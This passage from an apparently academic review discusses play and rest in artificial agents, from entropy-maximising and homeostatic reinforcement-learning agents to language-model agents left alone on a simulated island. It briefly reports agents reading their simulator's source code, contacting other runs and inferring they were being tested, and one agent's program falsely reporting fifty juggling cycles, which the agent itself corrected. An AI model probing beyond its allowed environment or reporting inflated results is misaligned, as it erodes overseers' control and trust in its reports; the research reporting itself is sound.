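The designers also decide what counts as an action. In the table of panels, four buttons that all do the same thing are worth as much to an occupancy agent with $\beta = 0$ as four that do different things. Engineers could therefore attract the agent to a dull corner of the room by filling it with useless buttons. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a similar paradox, in which a gambler who follows the principle finds a roulette wheel with a vast number of possible bets and never leaves. *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also from 2026, argues that every agent that maximises an internal reward has its own dark room, which is the state that rewards it most. The paper's example is a laundry robot that values only cleaning dirty clothes.

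The occupancy agent does well on Burghardt's fifth criterion for play, because it behaves more freely when well fed and more purposefully when hungry, and nobody wrote that link into its objective. The quadruped also provides a serious version of its movement to compare with its wandering, since it first walked directly to the food. The swinging pole is a better candidate for play than the mouse's circuits, which are doubtful because they gave the mouse access to the food.

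The fourth criterion is harder to meet. A playing animal repeats a recognisable act with variations, but an agent that maximises entropy has no reason to repeat anything. In the room of blocks, it would pick blocks up, drop them and push them about, and sometimes one would land on another. It would build a second, crooked tower only by chance, or if towers opened up new things to do. A useful experiment would put an occupancy agent in such a room and count how often it returned to the same activity, compared with an agent that chose randomly among safe actions.

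### Whether such an agent ever rests

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues want a theory in which movement "never ends", and their agent in the four rooms more or less behaves that way, because its pauses are usually too brief to count as much of a rest. Staying still is one of its nine possible actions. With plenty of energy and no walls nearby, it picks each action about equally often, so it stays still about one step in nine, but the chance that it stays still for five steps in a row is only about 1 in 59,000.

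The homeokinetic robot is even less able to rest, because stillness makes its loop insensitive and raises $E$. The empowered agent in the middle of its room comes closest to resting. While it has energy it stays there, although it could move, and it sets off again without prompting when it needs food. This fits the definition of rest fairly well, but the same agent does almost nothing that looks like play.

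An occupancy agent could have a reason to rest if inactivity restored something it needed for later activity. In the four-room environment, resting restored nothing, because the agent lost one unit of energy per step whether it moved or not. Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that muscle pain and fatigue evolved as warnings, since an animal that thrashed its limbs as variably as possible would soon damage its joints. Designers would have to give an agent a body that gets tired, but it would then rest in order to move more later, without being rewarded for resting.

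## The case that bodily needs and selection produce changing preferences

Designers can give an agent a body that gets hungry and tired, and let that body supply all its reward. The agent will prefer food when hungry and rest when tired, so its preferences will change with its needs. To explain play, people who favour this approach add selection over generations. If animals that played while well fed and safe left more descendants than animals that didn't, their offspring would have inherited a liking for play. Artificial agents could acquire that liking in the same way.

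### Reward as relief from need

Reinforcement learning explains how an agent learns to get rewards, but not why anything is rewarding in the first place. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, warn that the usual account of animals is circular, because it holds that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. They avoid the circle by defining reward in terms of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as its temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal value called the set point. The agent's drive is the distance between its present state and these set points:

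$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $H_t$ is the state of the body at time $t$, $h_{i,t}$ is one regulated quantity, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n$ and $m$ control the shape of the function. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

A meal therefore rewards a hungry agent and punishes a full one, because it takes the full one past its set point.

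Suppose an agent has a hunger of 6 and a fatigue of 3, and both set points are 0. With $n = m = 2$, its drive is $\sqrt{6^2+3^2} = \sqrt{45}$, or about 6.71. Eating lowers hunger by 2 but raises fatigue by 1. Resting lowers fatigue by 2 but raises hunger by 1.

| Meals so far | Hunger, fatigue | Drive | Reward for eating | Reward for resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 3 | 6.71 | +1.05 | −0.36 |
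| 1 | 4, 4 | 5.66 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| 2 | 2, 5 | 5.39 | −0.61 | +1.14 |

The agent starts by eating. After one meal it is indifferent between eating and resting, and after two it prefers to rest, although the reward rule and the effects of both actions haven't changed. With these numbers, eating is better whenever hunger exceeds fatigue, and resting is better whenever fatigue exceeds hunger. The designers didn't write that rule, but it follows from what they wrote.

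Each need also affects how much the agent values satisfying the others. A snack that only lowers hunger from 6 to 4 is worth 2 to a fully rested agent, but 1.06 to one with a fatigue of 8. As Keramati and Gutkin put it, "one does not play chess, or even search for sex, on an empty stomach." Food is also worth more to a hungrier animal, but the straight-line distance reflects this only when the agent is also tired. With a fatigue of 8, the snack is worth 1.06 at a hunger of 6 and 0.70 at a hunger of 4, while a fully rested agent gets 2 from it in both cases. If $n$ is larger than $m$, as Keramati and Gutkin propose, the snack is worth more to a hungrier agent even when it is fully rested. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the rested agent gets 20 from the snack at a hunger of 6 and 12 at a hunger of 4.

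### Planning for needs

An agent that looked only one step ahead would manage its body badly. In the table, the agent's rest after its second meal brings it to (3, 3). Another meal and another rest bring it to (2, 2). From there, either eating or resting would raise its drive from 2.83 to 3, so a short-sighted agent would stop. But a meal followed by a rest would take it to (1, 1), where its drive is only 1.41. Reinforcement learning counts later rewards, so it can teach the agent to accept the small rise in drive. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) compares such detours to a fever, in which the body leaves its ideal temperature for a while to fight off an infection.

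Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises this reward also minimises its total drive over time, provided it discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so an agent that starved for a week and then ate would score the same as one that ate every day.

The agent can also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but this effect gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned the same response. So if an agent rests when it isn't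 tired, it may be preparing for exertion it expects.

Another of their examples helps separate learning from a change in need. When thirsty animals found a new key that delivered water, they pressed it more and more often, then less and less. In the model, pressing increases while the agent learns what the key does and decreases as its thirst goes away. Someone who saw only the decrease might mistake the agent's reduced thirst for a loss of interest in the key.

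### Why a satisfied agent would do nothing

The same arithmetic makes play hard to explain. Once hunger and fatigue are both 0, the drive cannot fall any further. If building a tower of blocks made the agent one unit hungrier and one unit more tired, it would raise the drive by 1.41. Eating would raise it even more. The agent does best to stay still until a need returns or it expects one. Needs can therefore explain why an animal stops playing when it is hungry, but they don't explain why a well-fed animal starts to play.

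Reviewers for eLife raised a broader version of this problem with Keramati and Gutkin's paper. People and many other animals overeat, take drugs and otherwise disturb their bodies' balance. The theory can explain some of these cases. Animals judge food by taste before they digest it, so they can find saccharin rewarding although it contains no calories. The same explanation could cover a kitten chasing string, which moves a bit like a mouse. But that would make play a mistake about food, and a child who builds a crooked tower on purpose doesn't seem to be making a mistake.

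Bodily needs explain exploration better. An animal that has found water but no food must keep using the water while it searches elsewhere for food. *Emergence of Implicit World Models* (2024) puts an agent's need to maintain its own existence before its curiosity, and suggests as a hypothesis that exploration could emerge if agents with such needs also learned how to learn. Yoshida (2025) set out to test one part of this hypothesis, whether agents with memory and bodily needs learn how to learn when the best option keeps changing.

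Supporters disagree about whether needs are enough. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), rewards based on the body still guide an agent when there is nothing new to discover, whereas curiosity rewards rely on signals from outside the body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin see the two kinds of reward as complementary and suggest adding a curiosity reward to help an agent with bodily needs explore. That may work well, but the designer would be building in the curiosity, as in Oudeyer's robots.

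### Simulated bodies that learn to feed themselves

Researchers have since tried the homeostatic reward on agents that must learn to control a whole body. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, used a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. It lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue balls of food, each colour supplying a different nutrient. The animal's levels of both nutrients fell steadily. If it started at its set point and ate nothing, it would die after about five and a half minutes, and each ball replaced about 33 seconds' worth of its nutrient. Too much of either was also fatal.

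The animal's reward was the fall in its drive, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting its body. It learned to walk to the food and chose colours according to which nutrient it lacked. The designers had not rewarded walking or any colour, but they had specified the set point, how fast nutrients ran down, the limits at which the animal died and the upright posture it should keep.

Changing the animal's metabolism also changed what it preferred. In one version, a surplus of either nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other. These animals ate only when short of both, and then they took food of either colour. In another version, one nutrient had no effect on the body, and the animals' intake of it varied freely. The reward formula was the same each time, and the results resembled three feeding patterns that biologists have found in locusts. This is good evidence that an agent's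 preferences can depend on its body without a change in its reward formula.

Some preferences persisted after they stopped being useful. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues stopped the training and tested the animals in fields where balls of every colour had the same contents. In fields where the balls contained mostly red nutrient, animals with the first metabolism consumed far too much of it. The researchers suggest that animals short of blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, even though those balls now contained mostly red nutrient.

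A more complex world can produce a wider range of behaviour from the same kind of reward. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* describes agents with bodily needs that learned to find food, collect water, attack enemies and build shelters in the game Crafter. Shelters provide no food, but they seem to help the agents stay alive long enough to satisfy other needs. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), agents that had to balance several needs against the effort of moving began to plan ahead when resources were sparse.

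Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several ways of turning needs into rewards and found that rewarding the change in drive worked best. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes work by Dulberg and colleagues in which each need had its own learner and the learners competed to choose the next action. This did better in complex environments than a single learner with one combined reward, which supports Vamplew and colleagues' point about keeping rewards separate.

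### Whether tired agents rest

The four-legged animal couldn't get tired, but it had a reason to stop moving, because standing still avoided the penalty for effort. Some of the animals that could substitute one nutrient for another walked to food at regular intervals and then stopped, but Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues mention this only as a possible reason why some of their results varied so little.

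Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, built an agent that gets tired. It lived in a square containing two resources and could walk, run, consume a resource or sleep. Its muscle fatigue grew as it moved without resting, and its sleep fatigue grew as it stayed awake. At first the agent wandered, ran short of both resources and quickly got tired. After thousands of steps, it walked directly to whichever resource it needed, and its fatigue settled at a low level.

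But the designers had written much of this rest into the program. Above one level of muscle fatigue the agent could no longer run, and above another it could no longer walk. Above a certain level of sleep fatigue, sleeping was the only action left, so the agent did not choose it. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurençon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version in which excessive fatigue also caused rest periods.

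The 2024 agent could also sleep before it reached that point. Its drive counted the two resources but not fatigue, so sleeping brought no direct relief and would have been worthwhile only to avoid being stuck later, far from food. Laurencon and colleagues' results show how tired the agent was over time but do not separate this voluntary sleep from forced sleep. In the table of meals and rests, by contrast, fatigue is part of the drive, so the agent gets a reward for resting. It rests by choice, but the designers have made rest valuable in itself.

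### How selection can produce sleep

Selection offers another explanation for rest. *The evolution of sleep is inevitable* (2016) argues that sleep evolves because it helps an organism use limited energy efficiently in a changing environment. The model compares activity patterns with the same total activity. Suppose an animal has enough energy for 12 hours of full activity a day, and that an hour of full activity yields 3 units of food during the 12 hours of daylight and 1 unit in the dark. If it is half active all the time, it gets $6 \times 3 + 6 \times 1 = 24$ units. If it is fully active all day and sleeps all night, it gets 36. If an hour of full activity always yielded 2 units, both patterns would give 24, and the animal would have no reason to sleep.

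This argument leaves out any benefit sleep might have for the body or brain. *Temporal differentiation and the optimization of system output* suggests one. In its model, a brain can process more if it takes in information at one time and organises it at another. Sleep could then evolve even where day and night made no difference, although a day-night cycle would still influence when it happened. The two models are compatible, and neither requires a learning agent to discover sleep during its own life.

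Acerbi, McNamara and Nunn (2008), in *To Sleep or Not to Sleep*, simulated animals whose daily timetables evolved. Each animal had 24 genes, one for every hour of the day. Each gene made the animal eat, sleep, or do whichever it needed more. When food and sleeping places were far apart, selection favoured one long sleep over several short ones, because each change of activity required a journey. The animals also slept less when food patches ran out faster. The need for sleep was built in, but the timing and length of sleep evolved.

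### Evolved rewards

Selection can also shape what an agent finds rewarding, which bodily needs alone don't explain. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), Ackley and Littman simulated creatures evolving in a world with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. The first rated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The second controlled its actions and learned to bring about situations that the first rated highly. No outside score determined which creatures reproduced. Those that gathered enough energy did, while those that starved or were killed by carnivores did not. Populations that could both learn and evolve tended to last longer than those that could do only one.

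The first network works like a reward the creature is born with. A family whose networks gave high ratings to being near plants could do well even if its members had to learn how to reach them. Inherited tastes need not be limited to food and safety, since selection favours any taste that leads to more offspring.

Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010) found that a preference for manipulating things can help an agent get food. Their agent lived on a small grid with two boxes that it could open, and they measured its fitness by how often it ate. In one version, the boxes held food only during the second half of the agent's life. They trained agents on many reward functions and looked for the ones whose agents ate most. The best ones rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with these rewards opened boxes throughout the first half of life, when the boxes were empty, and could use the skill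 as soon as food appeared.

A hypothetical example shows why selection favors a reward for opening boxes. Suppose a life lasts 10,000 steps, food becomes available at step 5,000, learning to open the boxes takes 1,000 steps, and a skilled agent eats once every ten steps. An agent that likes opening boxes has learned to open them before the food arrives, so it eats 500 times. An agent that likes only eating gets no reward until step 5,000, so it starts learning then and eats about 400 times. The taste for opening boxes helps the lineage, but the agent opens them even with no prospect of food. Lopes and Montesano cite this line of work for the idea that curiosity helps across a wide range of problems, even if it is useless for some.

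Opening the empty boxes looks a lot like play. It has no immediate use, it is rewarding in itself, and the agent later performs a serious version of the same activity. The case is weakest on Burghardt's fifth criterion, because the agent has no food throughout this period. Hunger can't shorten its life, so it never has to choose between opening boxes and staying alive. If it did, the experiment could show whether selection favours agents that put off play until they have eaten.

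### When play pays

Play uses energy and time and can expose a young animal to danger, so Burghardt's surplus resource theory predicts that it should appear where these burdens are easy to bear. According to the theory, the animal needs spare energy, a body capable of vigorous activity, and protection from hunger and stress, which its parents often provide. It must also benefit from stimulation that its surroundings don't otherwise offer. Play is more likely in animals whose way of life requires complicated behaviour in varied conditions.

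*To Play or Not to Play? That's a Resource Abundance Question* (Auerbach, Kanarek and Burghardt, 2015) models play as dependent on the abundance of resources. A simple calculation shows how selection could favour play when resources are plentiful. Suppose half of all years are good and half are lean. An animal that never plays has a 50 per cent chance of surviving to adulthood in a good year and a 40 per cent chance in a lean one, and has four offspring if it survives. Playing lowers these chances to 48 and 30 per cent, but skills learned through play raise the number of offspring to five.

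| Inherited tendency | Expected offspring, good year | Expected offspring, lean year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never plays | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Always plays | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| Plays only in good years | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Selection favours animals that play only when food is plentiful. Such an animal would behave as Burghardt's fifth criterion requires without working out the benefits of play.

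The result depends on the benefit. If play left the animal with four offspring, playing in a good year would reduce the expected number from 2.0 to 1.92, and selection would slowly remove it. Play without any lasting benefit could survive only if it did almost no harm or came along with something useful. This is plausible, because kittens raised without toys hunted as well as those raised with them. Different kinds of play may also bring different benefits, so *The Evolution of Two Types of Play* (Smaldino, Palagi and colleagues, 2019) treats physical and social play separately.

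Artificial agents may have less use for play than animals do. A kitten has to learn to hunt from scratch because no cat can copy its trained brain into its young. Engineers can copy a trained network into many robots, so that each starts with all the skills the original learned. Selection among such robots would favour play mainly where copied skills went out of date, for example because the robots' bodies or surroundings kept changing. Play is therefore likely to evolve in robots with needs only if each robot also has something important to learn for itself and a safe period in which to learn it.

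### Are needs and fitness functions designs?

A sceptic can object that this only moves the design elsewhere. The designers choose the needs, their set points and what counts as success, so an agent that pursues them is still doing what its designers asked. The objection has some force, because describing a goal as a need doesn't guarantee that the resulting behaviour is emergent. A designer could give an agent a "need" to stack ten blocks a day, with a drive that falls as it stacks each block. Its tower would be no more emergent than one built by an agent that earned a point per block.

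The usual reply is that hunger and fatigue can be described completely without reference to blocks or towers, so if a hungry, tired agent starts building, the idea of building did not come from its objective. This seems right. If the objection counts every fixed condition as design, it also rules out emergence everywhere, including in animals, which have set points too and live in a world whose rules they did not choose. Whether a behaviour is emergent depends on whether the rules specify it or reward it directly.

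By this standard, the experiments give mixed results. Walking emerged in the four-legged animal, because its designers specified joints and nutrients but no gait, although they did ask for an upright posture. The shelters in Crafter also emerged, at least with respect to the reward. Forced sleep in Laurencon and colleagues' agent did not emerge. The reversal between eating and resting is an intermediate case. The designers did not specify when the agent should switch, but they rewarded relief from both hunger and fatigue, and a line of algebra predicts the switch. Changing preferences therefore require only a very simple mechanism, and on their own they are weak evidence that anything interesting has emerged.

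Designers can let selection choose even the set points. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution could determine both the set points and the shape of the drive. *Homeostasis and evolution together dealing with novelties and managing disruptions*, by Vargas, Moioli and colleagues, describes a self-regulating system of this kind for robots, in which evolution sets the parameters. A sceptic can then object that the fitness function builds in the result. This objection applies to Ronald and Sipper's evolved rubbish collectors, because a score for collecting rubbish already describes the main result. A score for eating specifies much less about boxes, and Ackley and Littman used no score, but let creatures reproduce when they had enough energy.

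A subtler problem with the box experiment is that Singh and colleagues let the candidate rewards depend only on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open. Selection favored rewards for opening boxes, but the researchers had already picked out boxes as something a reward could depend on. Ackley and Littman's creatures judged their situation from what they sensed, which left more for selection to determine. A stronger test would combine the two approaches, with evolved rewards that depend only on raw sensor readings and a room full of objects, most of which never contain food. If the descendants played with some of those objects when well fed, their choice of toys could not be traced to a reward that the designers wrote.

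## What language-model agents do when left without a task

Curious robots, hide-and-seek teams and hungry simulated animals start with little idea of how to act, so they need some signal to learn from. A large language model can already read a description of a room, write a program and plan several steps ahead before anyone gives it a body. Some researchers therefore think that an agent built on such a model needs no reward while it runs. They expect that, given a world and enough time, it will find things to do, and that some of them will be play.

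One reason to expect this is that a language model can write down a whole goal and then work towards it, whereas curiosity rewards attach to single actions, as Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) point out in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. A language-model agent can decide to build a tower before it touches a block, while an agent with only a curiosity reward has to build its first one by chance.

The claim covers only the time when the agent is running, since the companies that make these models train them partly with rewards.

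### Thirteen agents on an island

Cloos and colleagues built their agent, Eko, from Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. They put thirteen copies on identical simulated islands and left each one alone for thirty hours. Each island had twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, the tallest a column called the Spire. The agents read a list of every object's position, size, orientation and colour, but received no images. They had six actions, which were to move to a place, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. Throwing the rock hard enough made new cubes appear, but the agents had to discover this themselves.

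A coding assistant normally stops when it considers its work done. To keep the agents going, a program opened each session with the word "Begin" and answered every ended turn with "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Every hour it cleared the conversation and restored the island, which erased any towers and left only the agent's files. One file was a log of events, which the agent was supposed to add to but never rewrite, and another held what it had learned. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a message to update the files.

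Wright (2026), in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*, quotes Cloos as wanting as few constraints as possible. The agents had no score, no battery and nobody to direct them, but they did have instructions, which described them as curious and included a template for the knowledge file. The template suggested that they label untested ideas as hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. An agent that ran experiments was therefore partly following instructions, though nobody told it what to test.

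Cloos and colleagues also had to hide the experiment from the agents. In early runs, some agents read the source code of their world, or found other agents' runs and interacted with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. For the main runs, the researchers gave each agent access only to its own files and its island.

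### Pictures, juggling and a memorial

The agents stacked cubes, climbed platforms, threw cubes through the ring as in basketball, and bowled the rock at cubes set up as pins. They started from the same state but soon began doing different things. Eight of the thirteen agents reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its last. Four built a tower at least ten cubes high.

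Agent 12 mostly made pictures. It laid out a figure on the ground in twenty-five sessions in a row, always using the same cubes and the ring. At the start of each session it read its list of earlier figures and chose a shape that wasn't on it. It made a heart, an hourglass, a butterfly and an anchor, and later a sailboat to go with the anchor. In its nineteenth hour it wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree, with routes that avoided the cubes it had already put down. This behavior fits Burghardt's fourth criterion well, which is that play is repeated but not rigidly stereotyped. The variety depended on the agent's files, since without its list it couldn't have known which shapes it had already made.

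Agent 10 spent part of its 22nd hour learning to juggle two blocks, which its notes listed as an unsolved challenge. It wrote a program that threw one block straight up, threw another a tenth of a second later, and then caught and rethrew each in turn. The program reported ten perfect cycles, and the agent called the method "bulletproof". It tried three blocks, which drifted too far away to catch, and then built a "Juggler's Monument" from cubes, the rock and the ring.

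Next the agent tried for fifty cycles, and the program reported success on all fifty in 2.4 seconds. A block thrown at that speed takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so fifty real cycles should have taken more than two minutes. The agent worked out that the block was still within reach for about 80 milliseconds after each throw, and that the program had been grabbing it again during that time. Only the first of the fifty cycles was real, and probably only the first of the earlier ten. The agent withdrew its record and added a pause between cycles. The first pause was too short and the agent missed a catch, but with a longer one it completed ten cycles in 30.7 seconds.

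Cloos and colleagues treat this as a striking case of activity pursued for its own sake. Nobody was checking the record, and the agent gained nothing by withdrawing it. The example is weakened a little by the template for the knowledge file, which told agents to rewrite a belief as soon as they had disproved it. That instruction explains why the agent corrected its notes, but not why it went back to juggle ten cycles properly.

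In the third episode, which newspapers liked best, agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube over the edge of the island early in its run. According to Wright, it then arranged four blocks in a diamond as a memorial, walked to each corner in turn, and stood in the centre for the rest of the session. The recording shows where the agent stood, but it can't show whether the agent missed the ring. Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it's left alone* notes that the study doesn't establish that the agents feel enjoyment or curiosity, and Cloos and colleagues also leave that question open.

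### Rest or idling

Some agents also spent time doing nothing. In its seventeenth hour, agent 9 finished a spiral galaxy made of blocks and wrote, "Resting on the edge of my galaxy." After that it took no action on the island and answered each prompt to continue with a single dot. This is about as close to silence as a language model can come, because it has to reply to every message.

This could fairly be called rest, because the agent could have moved and it stopped after finishing something. It had also been instructed not to waste time in an endless exchange with the automatic prompt, so it was not simply obeying. Cloos and colleagues call such periods "resting" because the agents often describe them as deliberate breaks.

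But they also report that, after a few hours in one conversation, the agents became less active and often fell into "idling loops", and that clearing the conversation every hour helped. This looks less like rest, since moving uses no energy for these agents and they had no exertion to recover from. The length of the conversation seems to have made them inactive. A language model continues the text it is given, so after twenty prompts and twenty dots, another dot may be the most likely continuation.

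If rest means inactivity that the agent chooses and can end by itself, what an agent did after sending dots helps show whether it was resting. An agent that sent ten dots and then started building something, although the prompt stayed the same, was plausibly resting, whereas one that sent dots until the reset made it active again was more likely stuck. Someone could count both cases from the recordings, but for now the label "rest" depends heavily on the agents' own descriptions. Agent 9's pause could count as rest, but the decline over several hours looks like idling.

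The automatic prompt raises a similar doubt about the active periods. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) describes a test for self-directed behaviour: remove whatever triggers an activity and see whether it still happens. Three task agents, including Claude Code, the program behind Eko, failed this test for everything they did while idle. Only a companion system passed, and its designers had given it a background process for generating thoughts. On the island, an agent without the prompt would presumably have stopped when it first ended its turn. So the prompt explains why the agents kept doing something, but not why one of them chose a butterfly.

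### Scoring the play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signatures of play, including rules that the agent made up for itself and activities that came back in new forms, as agent 12's pictures did. Agent 1 made up a rule when it placed eight cubes around a structure it called the Cathedral and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.

The third signature was make-believe. Agent 10 once laid out twelve blocks as a clock face, and when the real time reached 16:00, it set out to stand at four o'clock as the hour hand. The last signature was a goal pursued for its own sake but readily changed. Agent 1 carried the ring across the island to place it on top of the Spire, found that it wouldn't fit, tried a second platform, and settled for a third, which it called "a proper monument".

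The researchers also ran thirteen agents on each of two smaller Anthropic models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and compared their first ten hours with those of the Opus 4.7 agents. Another language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the transcripts and logs of three agents at a time, one from each group, with the models' names removed. It picked out episodes and scored each from 0 to 100 on every signature. Only movement or handling of objects could earn a score, so talking about a game earned nothing. The Opus 4.7 group's total score on each signature was about five times the Haiku group's, with Sonnet in between.

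These totals are hard to interpret because they are sums over episodes. Suppose one agent has ten episodes that each score 60 for make-believe, and another has two that each score 90. The first agent's total is 600 and the second's is 180, although the second agent's episodes are more imaginative. A weaker model might also attempt as many games as Opus but fail to get them going because it kept dropping the block or standing in the wrong place. The fivefold difference could therefore reflect competence or activity as much as playfulness.

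The score for the fourth signature has a different problem. Cloos and colleagues define the signature as activity pursued for its own sake, but the judge is told to rate how flexibly the agent directs itself. In their example of a top score, someone plans a tower, builds a second one instead of going higher, and connects the two with a bridge. A paid builder who changed the plan halfway through would score just as well, so a high score doesn't show that the activity was pursued for its own sake.

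The judge also comes from the same company as the agents it scored, so it may tend to rate prose like its own as meaningful. Comparing its scores with human ratings of a sample of the same episodes could test for this bias.

In a second analysis, a judge was asked to list every episode that clearly showed at least one signature, and was told that finding none was acceptable. It found 495 episodes in the thirteen main runs, or about 1.3 per agent per hour.

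Only two of the signatures, recurrence with variation and activity for its own sake, correspond closely to Burghardt's criteria. His fifth criterion doesn't help here because the agents had no needs. His third requires play to differ from the serious version of the same activity. The two could be compared in this study, since agents later built towers on request, but Cloos and colleagues used those towers to measure learning.

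### What thirty hours taught the agents

For this test, each of the thirteen experienced agents had an hour on a fresh island with a goal to achieve. The comparison group was thirteen new agents with the same model and instructions but no notes. The model had not changed during the thirty hours, so any advantage had to come from the notes.

| Goal | New agents | Experienced agents |
|---|---|---|
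| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 3.5 on average | 10.3 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | more than half failed | 3 of 13 failed |
| Build the tallest tower | about the same | about the same, but two reached only 4 blocks |

The island's twelve cubes are enough for two towers of five, so an agent that builds a third must have made new cubes with the rock. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 of 13 agents against 2 of 13 would occur about 4 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check on small samples. That is decent evidence for such small groups, and the results for two of the other goals differ in the same direction.

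Some new agents learned during the hour that throwing the rock could produce extra cubes. One built its two towers, said it couldn't build more with twelve blocks, and used the remaining time to try actions it hadn't used yet, such as jumping and throwing. It then noticed an extra cube beside the rock, threw the rock again to see whether more would appear, and went on to build five towers. So even an agent with a task may start exploring once it believes the task is finished.

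Cloos and colleagues tested which notes mattered by erasing one piece of knowledge from an agent's files and comparing the edited agent with an intact copy, running each five times on every goal. When they removed everything about making cubes from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores barely changed. When they removed the mid-jump throw from agent 1's, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

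The third erasure improved Agent 7, which had written that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. The note was false, and the agent built taller towers without it. Each erasure used a single agent's history, so the five runs show that the effect is repeatable for that agent's files, but not how often notes help or harm agents in general.

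Agent 12 made a worse mistake in its notes, recording as verified that jumping was useless for climbing and advising its future self not to waste time on the platforms. Other agents routinely jumped onto them, but agent 12 never stood on one in thirty hours. This error, which it never rechecked, may partly explain why it focused so much on pictures on the ground.

The most surprising discovery was the mid-jump throw. A block that Agent 1 threw straight up from the ground had reached a height of 19.55. The agent predicted that a throw in mid-jump would reach about 26, but the block reached 32.24. The agent suggested that the block was inheriting some of the agent's upward speed, and tested this by throwing a block on the way down from a jump. If only the height of release mattered, the block should still go higher than one thrown from the ground, but if it inherited the agent's speed, the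 fall should reduce its height. The block reached only 16.27.

The simulator's code confirms the explanation. A thrown object starts with the velocity

$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}}$$

where $s$ is the speed of the throw, up to 10, $\hat d$ is its direction and $\hat y$ points straight up. An agent rising at 10 units per second adds 3.5 to the block's upward speed, and one falling at 10 takes 3.5 away. Cloos and colleagues hadn't asked for the last term. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had put it in while writing the simulator, and they learned of it only because their agents did. Six of the thirteen found it independently.

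The agents were less careful with other explanations. One agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation has no aerodynamics. The ring only seemed to fly farther because the agent had compared measurements that weren't alike.

In the Czech Television (ČT24) report *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, Cloos argues that these gains are causal evidence that the agents' play shares some basic mechanisms with human and animal play. This claim seems too strong, because the new agents had no experience of any kind, so the comparison can't separate the effects of play from those of exploration. Agent 1's experiment with the falling throw was exploration by any definition, while agent 12's butterflies probably taught it little about throwing. A control group told to survey the island for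 thirty hours might have learned as much or more.

### Agents with nothing to throw

No independent group seems to have repeated the island study yet. Other researchers have left language-model agents without a task in simpler settings, with more mixed results.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) of TU Wien tested six models from four companies, each in three runs of ten cycles. When an agent finished a response, the program immediately restarted it with that response as a note to itself. The agent could store memories and message a human operator, but had no body and no objects. Its instructions described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said it had no task and could do what it wanted.

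Szeider sorted the eighteen runs into three patterns.

| What the agent did | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Gave itself a project and worked through it | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Ran experiments on its own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophised about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

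One agent running o3 began by recalling how ants find food. It then invented an ant-inspired search method that marked bad routes as well as good ones, worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced through the code step by step and found four bugs. An agent running Gemini predicted what it would do first in its next cycle, did something else, and called the failure a "fascinating result". The agents running Opus took up questions such as whether something that exists in separate cycles stays the same from one to the next. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep itself running after the session ended.

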